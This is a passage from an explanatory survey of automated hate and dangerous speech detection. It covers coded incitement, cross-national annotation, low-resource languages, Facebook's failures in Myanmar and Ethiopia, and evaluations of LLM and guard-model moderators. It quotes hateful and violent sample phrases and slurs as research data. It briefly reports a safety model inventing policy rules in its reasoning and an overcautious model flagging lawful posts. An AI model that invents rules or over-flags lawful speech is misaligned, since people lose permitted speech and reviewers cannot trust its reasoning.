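A coded threat looks harmless to outsiders, unlike a reclaimed slur, which looks worse than it is. In Swahili, *madoadoa* means spots, like a leopard's. In Kenya's Rift Valley it can also mean people from other ethnic groups who have settled there, and "removing the spots" can mean driving them out. Kenyans associate the word with the violence that followed the 2007 election and killed more than 1,000 people. In January 2022, police arrested a senator, Mithika Linturi, who had urged a rally in the Rift Valley town of Eldoret to remove the *madoadoa*.

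In 1994, Rwandan officials used an even more ordinary word when they told people to "work", which many listeners understood as an instruction to kill Tutsis. The interim president, Théodore Sindikubwabo, used such language in the southern prefecture of Butare on 19 April, and large-scale killing there followed. A lexicon could not usefully include "work", and one that included *madoadoa* would also flag posts about leopards and skin rashes. To interpret either word, a moderator has to know who is speaking, where, and what has recently happened.

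*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), by Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues, presents a glossary of more than 300 American dogwhistles, terms that carry a hateful message for insiders and an innocent one for everyone else. In the paper's tests, the language model GPT-3 recognised some kinds of dogwhistle far better than others. Perspective gave hateful sentences lower toxicity scores when a dogwhistle replaced a slur or the name of a group. Current models can probably recognise many more of these terms, partly because the glossary is public. That would not help much with codes that are new, regional or used mainly in speech.

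### The same English posts in five countries

Even people who share a language disagree about which posts are hateful. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) describes CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 English posts judged by people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The researchers took 980 posts from an older, mostly American collection. They found the other 600 on Reddit and YouTube by searching for groups and insults suggested by residents of the four countries other than the United States. Five people from each country judged every post, and the majority decided that country's label.

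All five labels matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain, and averaged 78.8%. Much of this disagreement came from differences between individuals rather than nationalities. Random groups of mixed nationality agreed on about 81% of the posts, so nationality lowered average agreement by only about two percentage points. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was about seven points lower than in the mixed groups.

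Lee and colleagues recruited American annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, Singaporeans through Tictag and everyone else through Prolific, so some of the differences between countries may come from differences between the platforms' workers.

Local annotators were not always the most likely to label a post hateful. One Singaporean post called the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Annotators in Australia and Britain labelled it hateful, but those in Singapore did not. They may have known that such complaints are common and mild. But most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent and Malays are a minority, so in a national majority vote, other annotators might also outvote the people the post attacks. The study did not compare ethnic groups within Singapore.

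Lee and colleagues also asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to judge the posts. It matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. A gap remained on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed (95.3% for American labels and 87.1% for Singaporean ones), so ambiguous posts do not fully explain it. Adding "in Singapore" to the question slightly lowered agreement with the Singaporean labels, to 73.3%.

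The model also did worse on the 600 locally collected posts than on the mostly American ones, whichever country's labels the researchers used. The drop was largest for South African labels, from 80.6% to 73.8%. Some local posts were hard to understand without knowledge of a particular place, such as one that called the EFF, a South African political party, a terrorist organisation. People from different countries also agreed less about the local posts, so unfamiliar references may account for only part of the drop.

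### Languages with few labelled posts

English has hundreds of thousands of labelled posts, but almost none of the world's more than 7,000 languages has a comparable supply. To fill the gap, developers first need annotators who speak the language and know the local conflicts. AfriHate, a 2025 project by Shamsuddeen Muhammad and others, recruited such annotators to label posts in fifteen African languages. Sabadin and colleagues report that the performance of models tested on AfriHate depended heavily on the language. Muhammad and colleagues also described cases in which platforms left posts in the Global South unmoderated, or removed them because of keywords taken out of context.

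*NaijaHate* (2024) shows why local posts matter even where people write in English. Tonneau and others labelled about 36,000 Nigerian tweets, including a random sample. Tests on selected data, the usual kind, overestimated performance on the random sample at least twofold. Further training on Nigerian tweets improved the classifiers, but moderators would still have to review about 10,000 flagged tweets a day to catch 60% of the hateful ones. *HateDay* later confirmed that detection is weak in many other places.

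Inconsistent spelling also makes hate speech harder to detect. Amharic, an Ethiopian language, has several letters for some sounds, so writers may spell the same word differently, and a program that counts words will treat each spelling as a separate word. Many Hindi speakers type in the Latin alphabet, which has no standard spelling for Hindi, and a word list in Hindi script won't match what they write. People also mix languages within a sentence, as in "Chalo na, let's go", so a Hindi classifier and an English one would each recognize only part of the post.

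Sabadin and colleagues measured some of these gaps with the English and multilingual versions of HateCheck. They tested five openly available systems on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech and on implicitly hateful sentences. The table shows results for a word list and two recent guard models, which are language models trained to screen what people ask chatbots. In each cell, the first number is the share of harmless sentences flagged and the second is the share of hateful sentences missed.

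| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard (8B) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53% / 61% | 26% / 9% | 61% / 1% |
| German | 31% / 83% | 31% / 16% | 65% / 6% |
| Arabic | 4% / 100% | 29% / 63% | 69% / 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% / 100% | 20% / 77% | 57% / 40% |

Neither guard model did well on both hateful and harmless sentences in any language. PolyGuard found almost all the English hate, but only by flagging most of the harmless sentences too. In Latin-script Hindi, it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences and still missed 40% of the hateful ones, so Hindi speakers would face too much censorship and get less protection than English speakers.

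A larger model helped in most of the languages, but only slightly in Arabic and not at all in Latin-script Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues calculated the probability that a system ranks a hateful sentence above a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across the other nine languages, a small version of Qwen3Guard averaged 0.65 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.81. With the larger version, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Latin-script Hindi. Native speakers could judge the same sentences, individually reaching balanced accuracies of 0.86 and 0.92.

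Like other HateCheck results, these figures are a poor guide to performance on a platform, and the guard models were not built for this task. Sabadin and Harding also work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems. They attribute the results to all five systems relying too much on vocabulary. They propose training classifiers to recognise acts such as threatening or isolating someone, because people do these things in every language. A classifier would still have to understand Amharic to recognise a threat in Amharic, and the study did not test the proposal.

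### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook encountered most of these problems at once in Myanmar. Reuters reported in August 2018 that the company had only two Burmese-speaking reviewers in early 2015. English-speaking staff could not rely on Facebook's translation tool either. Reuters found that it had translated a Burmese post calling for the killing of all "kalars", a derogatory term for Muslims and people of South Asian origin, as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook switched off Burmese translation soon after the report.

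In 2017, users complained that Facebook, in trying to act against the slur "kalar", had removed innocent posts and even posts that criticised the slur. The same syllables appear in the ordinary Burmese words for chair, camel and chickpea, and Burmese writers do not normally put spaces between words, so a simple search for the slur also finds these words. Facebook replied that it had meant to remove the word only when people used it to attack others, but had struggled to enforce this because the context was difficult to understand.

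Automatic detection was also harder in Burmese because most people's phones used Zawgyi, an encoding for Burmese letters that conflicts with Unicode, the international standard. Two posts could look identical on screen but contain different sequences of characters, so a program trained on one encoding might not recognise text in the other.

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission later called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. BSR, a consultancy Facebook had hired to assess its effect on human rights, concluded that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to foment division and incite violence. Facebook agreed. It said it had more than 60 Burmese-speaking reviewers by June 2018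 and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year. It also said its software had found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. These proactive rates cover only the hate speech Facebook removed, so they don't measure recall. Neither inquiry measured how many attacks Facebook posts had caused.

### Facebook in Ethiopia

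Ethiopia has more than 80 languages. In November 2021, a year into the war between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region, Meta said it could review posts in four of them: Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. It said its software could detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo, which left out Tigrinya, the main language of Tigray. Meta also reported that it had acted on more than 92,000 items of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and that it had found about 98% of them before users reported them.

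In 2022, Global Witness and Foxglove, two campaign groups based in Britain, tested Facebook's moderation by submitting 12 advertisements in Amharic that contained severe hate speech, including calls to kill people. Facebook approved all 12, and the groups withdrew them before anyone could see them. Meta replied that it had invested heavily in local expertise and languages in Ethiopia, but that people and machines make mistakes. Twelve advertisements are too few to estimate an error rate, and advertisements go through a different review from ordinary posts. But bad luck is unlikely to explain why Facebook missed all of them, because the texts were explicit and in a language that Meta said it covered.

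According to Sabadin and colleagues, Amnesty International found in 2023 that Meta's systems had failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans, and that Meta's algorithms had amplified such content.

Armed men killed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside the family home in Bahir Dar on 3 November 2021, and his death is now the subject of a lawsuit. His son, Abrham Meareg, alleges that Facebook posts in the preceding weeks showed the professor's photograph, identified the neighbourhood and falsely accused him of helping Tigrayan forces. Abrham says he reported the posts, but that Facebook removed one only after the killing and left another online for much longer.

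Abrham Meareg, the Amnesty researcher Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta in December 2022. They filed the case in Nairobi because reviewers there handled posts from Ethiopia. They want a compensation fund of about $1.6 billion, more moderators, and changes to the algorithms that promote posts. Meta says that its rules forbid hate speech and incitement, and that it employs people with local knowledge to enforce them. It also argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction, but the High Court rejected that argument in April 2025 and allowed the case to go ahead. The court did not decide whether the allegations are true or whether the posts led to the killing.

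If the son's account is right, better coverage of Amharic might not have been enough. A post can include a photograph, a neighbourhood and an accusation of helping the enemy without using a slur or insulting Tigrayans. A reviewer would have had to know that the professor was Tigrayan, that the accusation was false, and what could happen to someone accused of this in Bahir Dar that autumn.

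## Language models that classify from a written definition

A classifier trained on labelled posts learns its definition of hate speech from thousands of individual labelling decisions. If the definition changes, someone has to relabel the posts and retrain the classifier. When Meta stopped protecting migrants from accusations of theft, for example, any dataset labelled under the old policy would have needed a new label for "Immigrants are thieves". A large language model can take the written policy as input, so a moderator can make the same change by editing a sentence.

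### From examples to instructions

In zero-shot classification, the model gets instructions but no labelled examples. A developer writes a prompt that contains the policy, the post and a request for a verdict, such as "Yes" or "No". Language models calculate a probability for each possible next word, so the developer can also turn the verdict into a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75, which the platform can compare with a threshold as before. The developer no longer needs labelled posts for training, but still needs them to check whether the verdicts are accurate.

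Language models can also give reasons for their decisions. The models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) return a justification with each decision, along with the policy clause that supports it. In one case, Qwen3.5 labelled a post a threat because the post called for a government to be destroyed and said "Kill it with fire!", and cited a clause against promoting violence or harm towards others. A moderator who reads this can object that the phrase is a figure of speech, whereas a score of 0.75 alone would not show that the model had relied on it.

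### Fixed services and models that accept any policy

OpenAI and the French company Mistral offer moderation endpoints, services that score a text for fixed categories such as hate and return a yes-or-no verdict for each. Like Perspective, they are simple to use, but customers cannot change the definition. General models such as GPT-4o accept any policy, but their developers did not build them mainly for moderation.

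In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open models trained to label text under whatever policy the user supplies. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger model has 117 billion adjustable weights, uses 5.1 billion of them at a time, and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The tool described in Mozilla.ai's guide *gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the model the policy as its standing instructions. The model then writes out its reasoning and ends its reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

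The table shows results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Safety Reasoner is a similar model that OpenAI uses internally.

| Model | Posts labelled correctly under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
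| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The percentages in the second column are low partly because the model had to apply several policies at once, and one mistake counted as failure. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were seven and errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time on each would get all seven right for 0.9⁷, or 48%, of posts. None of the three tests measures hate speech separately, and ToxicChat consists of messages people typed to a chatbot, so the table is weak evidence of how well these models detect hateful posts on a social network.

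OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the gpt-oss-safeguard models are too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what Safety Reasoner examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. With this setup, the written policy affects only the posts that the smaller classifiers pass on. If those classifiers find 80% of the hateful posts and the larger model recognises 90% of the hateful posts it receives, the whole system finds 72%.

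The model's written reasoning also needs checking, because OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy the model was given.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Someone who asks a model about hate speech without defining it gets a verdict based on whatever the model absorbed in training. To compare these built-in notions, Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, assembled more than 1.3 million English sentences from interchangeable parts. A hateful sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and continues with one of 55 hostile phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Nearly all the sentences then add one of 70 further phrases:

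- 25 weak incitements, such as "and we need to protest against them immediately"
- 25 strong incitements, such as "and they need to be exterminated"
- 20 specific calls to action, such as "Let's burn their building down."

The paper reports 958,500 hateful sentences, which fits 54 hostile phrases rather than 55 (2 × 125 × 54 × 71, counting the option of adding nothing). It also reports 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones. The groups include Muslims, refugees and gay people, but also Boomers, Ivy League students and racists, and some of the group names are slurs.

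Fasching and Lelkes ran the sentences through the OpenAI and Mistral endpoints, four general models and Perspective. Mean scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. GPT-4o averaged 0.569, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's endpoint fell between 0.583 and 0.714, and Mistral Large averaged 0.797.

These scores do not all measure the same thing. The general models rated severity from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning moderate hate speech, whereas Mistral's endpoint gives a confidence score for whether a text breaks its rules. A sentence that is clearly but mildly hateful should therefore get a middling score from the general models and a high one from Mistral's endpoint. Perspective's score measures toxicity. Mistral's threshold for flagging a sentence was 0.629, while OpenAI's appeared to be about 0.40, so only OpenAI's endpoint would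 flag a sentence that scored 0.5 on both.

The scores also cannot be checked against correct answers, because nobody labelled the sentences. The hateful set includes "Some graduate students are too sensitive", which would not be hate speech under Norwegian law or Meta's policy. A mean of 0.943 is therefore not better than a mean of 0.514.

The systems disagreed most about groups that hate speech rules often leave out. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.417 on OpenAI's endpoint and 0.943 on Mistral's. Mean scores by category were highest for sexual orientation (0.822), race (0.786) and gender (0.769), and lowest for special interests such as animal rights activism (0.500). Fasching and Lelkes treat this gap between categories as unequal protection, but a system that correctly applied a closed list of protected characteristics would show the same pattern. Slurs also exaggerate the gap,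 since they appear to make up five of the eight terms for sexual orientation.

The paper does not report scores for each of the three levels of incitement, so it does not show whether scores rise as the call to harm gets stronger. For dangerous speech, that matters more than the average score. Mistral's endpoint leaves little room for a difference between levels, because the middle half of its scores for hateful sentences lies within a range of 0.014. A platform could hardly use such scores to prioritize calls for extermination over complaints about a group's manners. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that Fasching and Lelkes are examining the effect of incitement and calls to action, and comparing the systems with human judgments.

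Claude and OpenAI's endpoint disagreed more clearly about whether a slur is enough to make a positive sentence hateful. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" with racial slurs, mostly against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.855 and 0.998, while those of OpenAI's endpoint were between 0.018 and 0.142. Either could be right, since the speaker might be sneering or reclaiming the word.

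The names of some groups also sharply raised the scores from Mistral's endpoint. It scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's endpoint scored it 0.03. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems' scores averaged below 0.02, but those from Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1.

The researchers left a definition out of their main prompt, so the study does not test how well models follow one. They had first tried ten prompts, some with definitions, on 1,000 sentences, and each model's answers barely changed from one prompt to the next. This suggests a short definition may have little effect on what a model classifies as hate speech. However, Girón and colleagues cite other work in which adding or removing parts of a definition changed the classifications substantially. The general models in the study date from 2024, and the companies may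 have changed their endpoints since the tests.

### Prompting with a criminal statute

A criminal statute is a harder test of whether models follow a definition, because much hateful speech is legal. Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred with three months to five years in prison. The variant in its first clause has three conditions:

offence = (incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures) AND (targets a protected group, a section of the population, or a person for belonging to one) AND (is suited to disturbing the public peace)

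Von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, illustrates these conditions with a post that calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and a subhuman race that deserves to be wiped out. The post calls for violence against a national group, but von Cossel argues that it is not an offence under this clause because it is not suited to disturbing the public peace, since a majority does not face a realistic threat of exclusion. The public peace condition resembles Benesch's attention to context, and whether it is met cannot be determined from the wording of the post.

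Von Cossel compared three ways of using the statute. One prompt named the section and requested a verdict. Another supplied the full text, defined each condition, explained how the conditions relate, and told the model to work through them. In the third method, Rulemapping, the model assessed each condition separately, with guidance drawn from legal commentaries and court decisions, and a fixed program combined its answers. The test used 868 German posts on which two lay annotators had agreed.

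| Model | Section named: precision / recall | Full definitions: precision / recall | Separate questions: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.35 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.37 / 0.91 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.83 / 0.84 |
| o1 | 0.34 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.48 / 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
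| GPT-5 mini | 0.33 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.14 |

With either single prompt, the models flagged nearly every criminal post but also many lawful ones. Adding the definitions helped little. For instance, most models flagged Holocaust denial, which German law bans in a different subsection from the one they were told to apply. GPT-5.1 had also flagged too much when Tonneau and colleagues gave it a definition of hate speech.

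Separate questions raise precision because one correct "no" is enough to keep the model from flagging a lawful post. If a post meets none of the three conditions, and the model wrongly answers "yes" to each question 30% of the time with independent errors, it flags the post 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. Separate questions also lower recall, because the model must answer "yes" to all three to flag a criminal post. At 95% accuracy on each question, again with independent errors, it finds 0.95³, or 86%, of criminal posts. This is why the overcautious GPT-5 mini found almost none.

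The best figures are probably too high, because leaving out the posts on which the annotators disagreed removed many hard cases. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, precision with separate questions was 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Mistral Large, though these figures are rough because only nine of the posts were criminal. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which shares its name with the method.

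Judging from the published scores, about 9% of the 868 posts were criminal, a far higher share than on a platform. Mistral Large wrongly flagged roughly 1.4% of the lawful posts. If only 0.7% of posts were criminal, the same error rates would give a precision of about 31% instead of 86%.

Splitting the statute into parts had helped less when researchers trained a classifier for each part. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020), which introduced the task, reported an F1 of 0.39 for a classifier trained directly on the final verdict and 0.42 for one that combined separate models with a decision tree. The separate models learned to detect incitement to violence but almost never detected incitement to hatred.

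Language models have done less well on other offences. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tested four small open models on Germany's insult and defamation laws, sections 185–187, which protect personal honour rather than groups. Each model's best setup missed between 26% and 57% of the criminal posts, and precision never exceeded 0.445. More legal detail generally helped, and so did labelled examples in the prompt. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5, given only the numbers and titles of the sections, had a macro F1 of 0.440, well below the 0.644 of a program that copied the label of the most similar training post. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using such models to sort posts for human review, not to decide alone.

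### Ten questions and a learned tree

A lawyer can read the conditions for an offence, and how they combine, in the statute. Research datasets have no such text, since annotators often apply rules that nobody wrote down. The method of Girón and colleagues, xList-Hate, therefore keeps the questions fixed but learns from labelled posts how to combine the answers. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to each of ten questions:

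1. Does the text target someone because of a protected characteristic?
2. Is it hostile or derogatory?
3. Does it use a slur?
4. Does it dehumanise or vilify the group?
5. Does it blame the group for society's problems?
6. Does it advocate discrimination or exclusion?
7. Does it threaten or wish for harm?
8. Does it incite or endorse violence?
9. Does the writer endorse the message, as opposed to quoting or satirising it?
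10. Would a reasonable member of the group feel attacked?

The model answers ten yes-or-no questions about a text, each in a separate prompt so that one answer cannot influence another. Each prompt includes a short rationale and a few worked examples, and none asks whether the text is hate speech. The ten answers are recorded as ones and zeros, and a small decision tree learns which of the 1,024 possible combinations the annotators of a particular dataset tended to call hateful. "Saying 'women are stupid' is pathetic" might get a "Yes" to the first question and a "No" to the ninth, and a moderator can follow the path from those answers to the classification.

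The checklist did better than a plain prompt asking for a verdict in almost every comparison. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the probability of ranking a random hateful post above a random harmless one rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on the HateXplain dataset and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck. Some of that gain may come from the worked examples and the tree's training on labelled posts from other datasets, neither of which the plain prompt had.

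Fine-tuned models are a tougher comparison for the checklist. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of three datasets and tested them on the others. They describe the checklist as more robust because it kept more of its original score on new data. But that measure divides the score on a new dataset by the score on the training dataset, which favours a method that started with a lower score. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the checklist on new data in 16 of the 24 cases, including all eight where the models had trained on the largest dataset, Measuring Hate Speech.

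The checklist's main advantage is that it avoids some severe failures. The Mistral model fine-tuned on HateXplain scored 0.524 on HateCheck, barely better than guessing, while the checklist version scored 0.947. Adapting the tree to a new definition takes almost no computing once the model has answered the questions. But answering ten questions took this model 1.24 seconds per post on one graphics processor, so a million posts would take about two weeks.

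### Polite hostility

Questions about slurs and threats help little when a writer calmly argues that a group harms the community and leaves readers to conclude that the group should go. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested 12 systems on 4,745 openly or implicitly hateful posts and three politer versions of each. One version gives reasons without abuse, another also replaces the group's name with a coded reference, and the last sounds like an ordinary post, often with a disclaimer. The table shows the share that each system classified as hateful.

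| System | Original | Reasoned | Coded group | Disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateRoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B, a guard model | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
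| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

General language models mostly did better than fine-tuned classifiers. However, the main test contained no harmless texts, so Gemma3-4B's high scores could partly reflect a tendency to flag anything about a minority.

Some of the decline occurs because hostility is harder to recognise in some versions of the texts. In a sample, at least two of three annotators recognised a hostile position in 85% of the reasoned versions, 76% of the coded ones and 64% of the disguised ones. Even if every text the systems flagged was one the annotators would confirm, the systems would have caught about half of the recognisably hostile texts in the reasoned version and a third in the disguised one.

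When the researchers added the unstated step in the argument, such as the claim that the group harms the community, Qwen3-4B's detection of the disguised posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Su and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to infer it. That is plausible, but adding the step also states much of what the writer had avoided saying.

Detection was weakest for hostility about politics and social class, where the texts most resemble ordinary debate. Su and colleagues designed all the politer versions to avoid explicitly breaking platform rules, so a model that applied such rules literally would be right to allow many of them. To catch these posts, a platform would have to prohibit some arguments because of their conclusions, however politely they were worded.

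## Classifiers built for threats, fear speech and calls to violence

Since 2020, several research teams have tried to detect kinds of speech such as threats, messages that spread fear of a group, and posts that promote violence, which are closer to dangerous speech than hate speech is. None could directly label dangerous speech as Benesch defines it, because annotators cannot tell whether a post makes its readers more willing to accept violence. So each team chose something that annotators could recognise in the text.

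### Direct threats in Arabic tweets

In *Understanding and Detecting Dangerous Speech in Social Media*, Alshehri, Nagoudi and Abdul-Mageed (2020) used "dangerous" to mean a direct threat of physical harm, made in return for something the other person did or failed to do. They listed 57 Arabic verbs with meanings such as "slaughter", "stab" and "burn", covering four regional dialects and Modern Standard Arabic. They used these verbs to build 286 phrases in which "I" or "we" harms "you", then searched Twitter for the phrases for two weeks and found 2.8 million tweets.

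Most tweets with such a phrase are harmless. Football fans write that they will slaughter the other team, and people in love write about burning with longing. Of the 5,011 tweets that the researchers labelled, 1,375, or 27%, were real threats by their standard. Two of the researchers labelled the tweets, and their agreement on the first 1,000, measured by kappa, was 0.57. They then agreed to count threats about sport and threats softened by a friendly emoji as safe, and one-word threats without context as dangerous.

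Kappa for the whole collection was 0.90, but the two researchers calculated it after discussing their disagreements at length and extensively revising those labels, so the earlier figure is a better guide to how consistently people would label new tweets.

Before training, Alshehri and colleagues deleted the 286 search phrases from the tweets so that the classifier could not rely on them. This was a reasonable precaution, but it also removed the threat itself, so "I slaughter you if you do anything" became roughly "if you do anything". The best classifier, a version of BERT already trained to recognise emotions in Arabic tweets, had a macro F1 of 59.6%, compared with 59.0% without the emotion training and 37.0% for a program that never flags anything.

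The researchers also added 1,590 offensive tweets from another collection to the training data, assuming that dangerous speech is a kind of offensive language, but macro F1 fell to 54.1%. Insults and threats apparently differ in more than severity, so examples of one are poor training data for the other.

These scores are uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The test set contained 254 safe tweets and 179 dangerous ones. A classifier with the reported average recall of about 60% could have labelled at most 67% of them correctly, yet the paper reports 78% accuracy.

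Even a perfect version of this classifier would miss most of what Benesch means by dangerous speech. About 78% of the threatening tweets mentioned another user, and many probably came from quarrels between two people. Such tweets are aimed at the intended victim, whereas dangerous speech is aimed at an audience that might turn on someone else. A threat also does not have to concern a group.

The search pattern also excludes the most important sentences, such as "We will burn them", which has the wrong object, and "They will burn our houses", which has the wrong subject and object. Alshehri and colleagues dropped phrases with "he" or "they" as the subject because a manual check suggested that these were almost never threats. That makes sense for finding threats, but a speaker who accuses another group of planning an attack has to use that kind of sentence.

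### Fear speech in Indian WhatsApp groups

Benesch has described the key feature of dangerous speech as persuading "people to perceive other members of a group as a terrible threat", according to Julia Angwin in *Updates from Julia*. Researchers who try to detect fear speech look for such messages. Most use the human rights scholar Antoine Buyse's 2014 definition of fear speech as expression aimed at instilling existential fear of an ethnic or religious group.

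In *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate*, Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2021) looked for messages spreading fear of Muslims in more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. According to one message they collected, Iran split from India in 1378 to become an Islamic nation, and Uttar Pradesh, Assam and Kerala are about to do the same. The message includes a request that every reader pass it on. The history is invented to make a takeover seem likely.

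The researchers selected posts that contained words for Muslims and had three students label each one. A post counted as fear speech if any part of it induced fear, which mattered because the fear speech posts averaged 500 words. The students found 1,142 distinct fear speech messages among 4,782. Adding near-copies found by software raised the totals to 7,845 fear speech posts and 19,107 others. These totals count each time a message was shared, about seven times for fear speech and five for the rest, so a classifier still has only 1,142 distinct fear speech messages to learn from.

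Existing hate speech tools did little better than chance on these posts. A lexicon of Indian hate terms had a macro F1 of 0.53 and a trained hate speech model had 0.49, while a coin flip for each post would give about 0.48. Saha and colleagues also compared toxicity scores from Perspective, which averaged 0.48 for fear speech and 0.57 for hate speech. The 155 hate speech posts came from a separate collection, so differences in length and source may explain part of the gap. A more informative comparison is between fear speech and posts about Muslims without fear speech. Their average toxicity was close, so a toxicity threshold would do little to separate these two groups.

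The best classifier that Saha and colleagues trained themselves was built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Their hardware limited it to 256 words or word fragments per message, about half of a typical post or less. Macro F1 was 0.65 using the beginning of each message, 0.68 using the end, and 0.71 using half from each. Precision for fear speech was only 0.51. The classifier flagged about 18,000 of the other posts that mentioned Muslims, but the researchers did not analyse these because roughly half the flags would have been wrong.

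Saha and colleagues examined 200 of the classifier's errors to see which words had influenced it. In some cases it had relied on common words unrelated to fear. In others it had identified that a post was about Muslims but failed to detect the fear, as in a message saying that Muslims had mercilessly attacked a funeral procession. Students also had trouble with the task. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.36, which Saha and colleagues point out is still better than in some hate speech projects.

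This label is much closer to dangerous speech than a direct threat is, because it concerns a group and the effect on people outside that group, and it requires no insult. The villager's warning about the families across the river would qualify if it named their religion. However, people can fear a group without condoning violence against it. Buyse's definition also covers only ethnic and religious groups, so it would exclude the altered kidnapping video, which frightened parents about unnamed criminals.

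Unusually, Saha and colleagues also surveyed the audience. They used Facebook advertisements to reach members of the WhatsApp groups and asked whether they believed claims taken from fear speech and would share them. Members of groups where fear speech circulated seemed more inclined to believe the claims than members of other groups. But only 119 people responded, the differences were not statistically significant, and people who already feared Muslims may have been more likely to join those groups.

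### From fear to provocation

Garg, Xu and Singh (2023), in *PACO*, returned to the same 1,142 fear speech messages and asked which sentences in them would provoke a reader. They drew 7,000 sentences and sorted them into four categories:

- 1,579 described past or invented misdeeds by Muslims.
- 1,065 attacked Islam, its leaders or Muslims in general.
- 433 urged readers to act against Muslims.
- 3,923 did none of these.

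The 433 calls to act are the most relevant to dangerous speech. Some are plainly about violence, such as advice to keep weapons at home to protect Hindus. Others are appeals to buy only from Hindus or to stop worshipping at Muslim tombs. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that a boycott falls outside dangerous speech, but they did not label violent and non-violent calls separately, so a classifier trained on the category would learn to treat them alike.

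The best model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, scored 0.851 for ranking sentences from one category above those from another, where guessing scores 0.5. Hate speech classifiers scored between 0.602 and 0.726 on the simpler task of separating provoking sentences from the rest, and the fear speech model scored 0.643. This comparison favours the new model, which was trained on sentences from the same collection. It was also a strange test for the fear speech model, because every sentence came from a message that people had already labelled as fear speech.

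Garg and Xu did the labelling themselves. After some practice they reached a kappa of 0.73 on 600 sentences, but each of the last 6,000 sentences had only one labeller. The paper gives no separate score for calls to act, so the overall score of 0.851 may reflect performance on the two larger categories more than on calls to act.

### How much fear speech there is, and what counts

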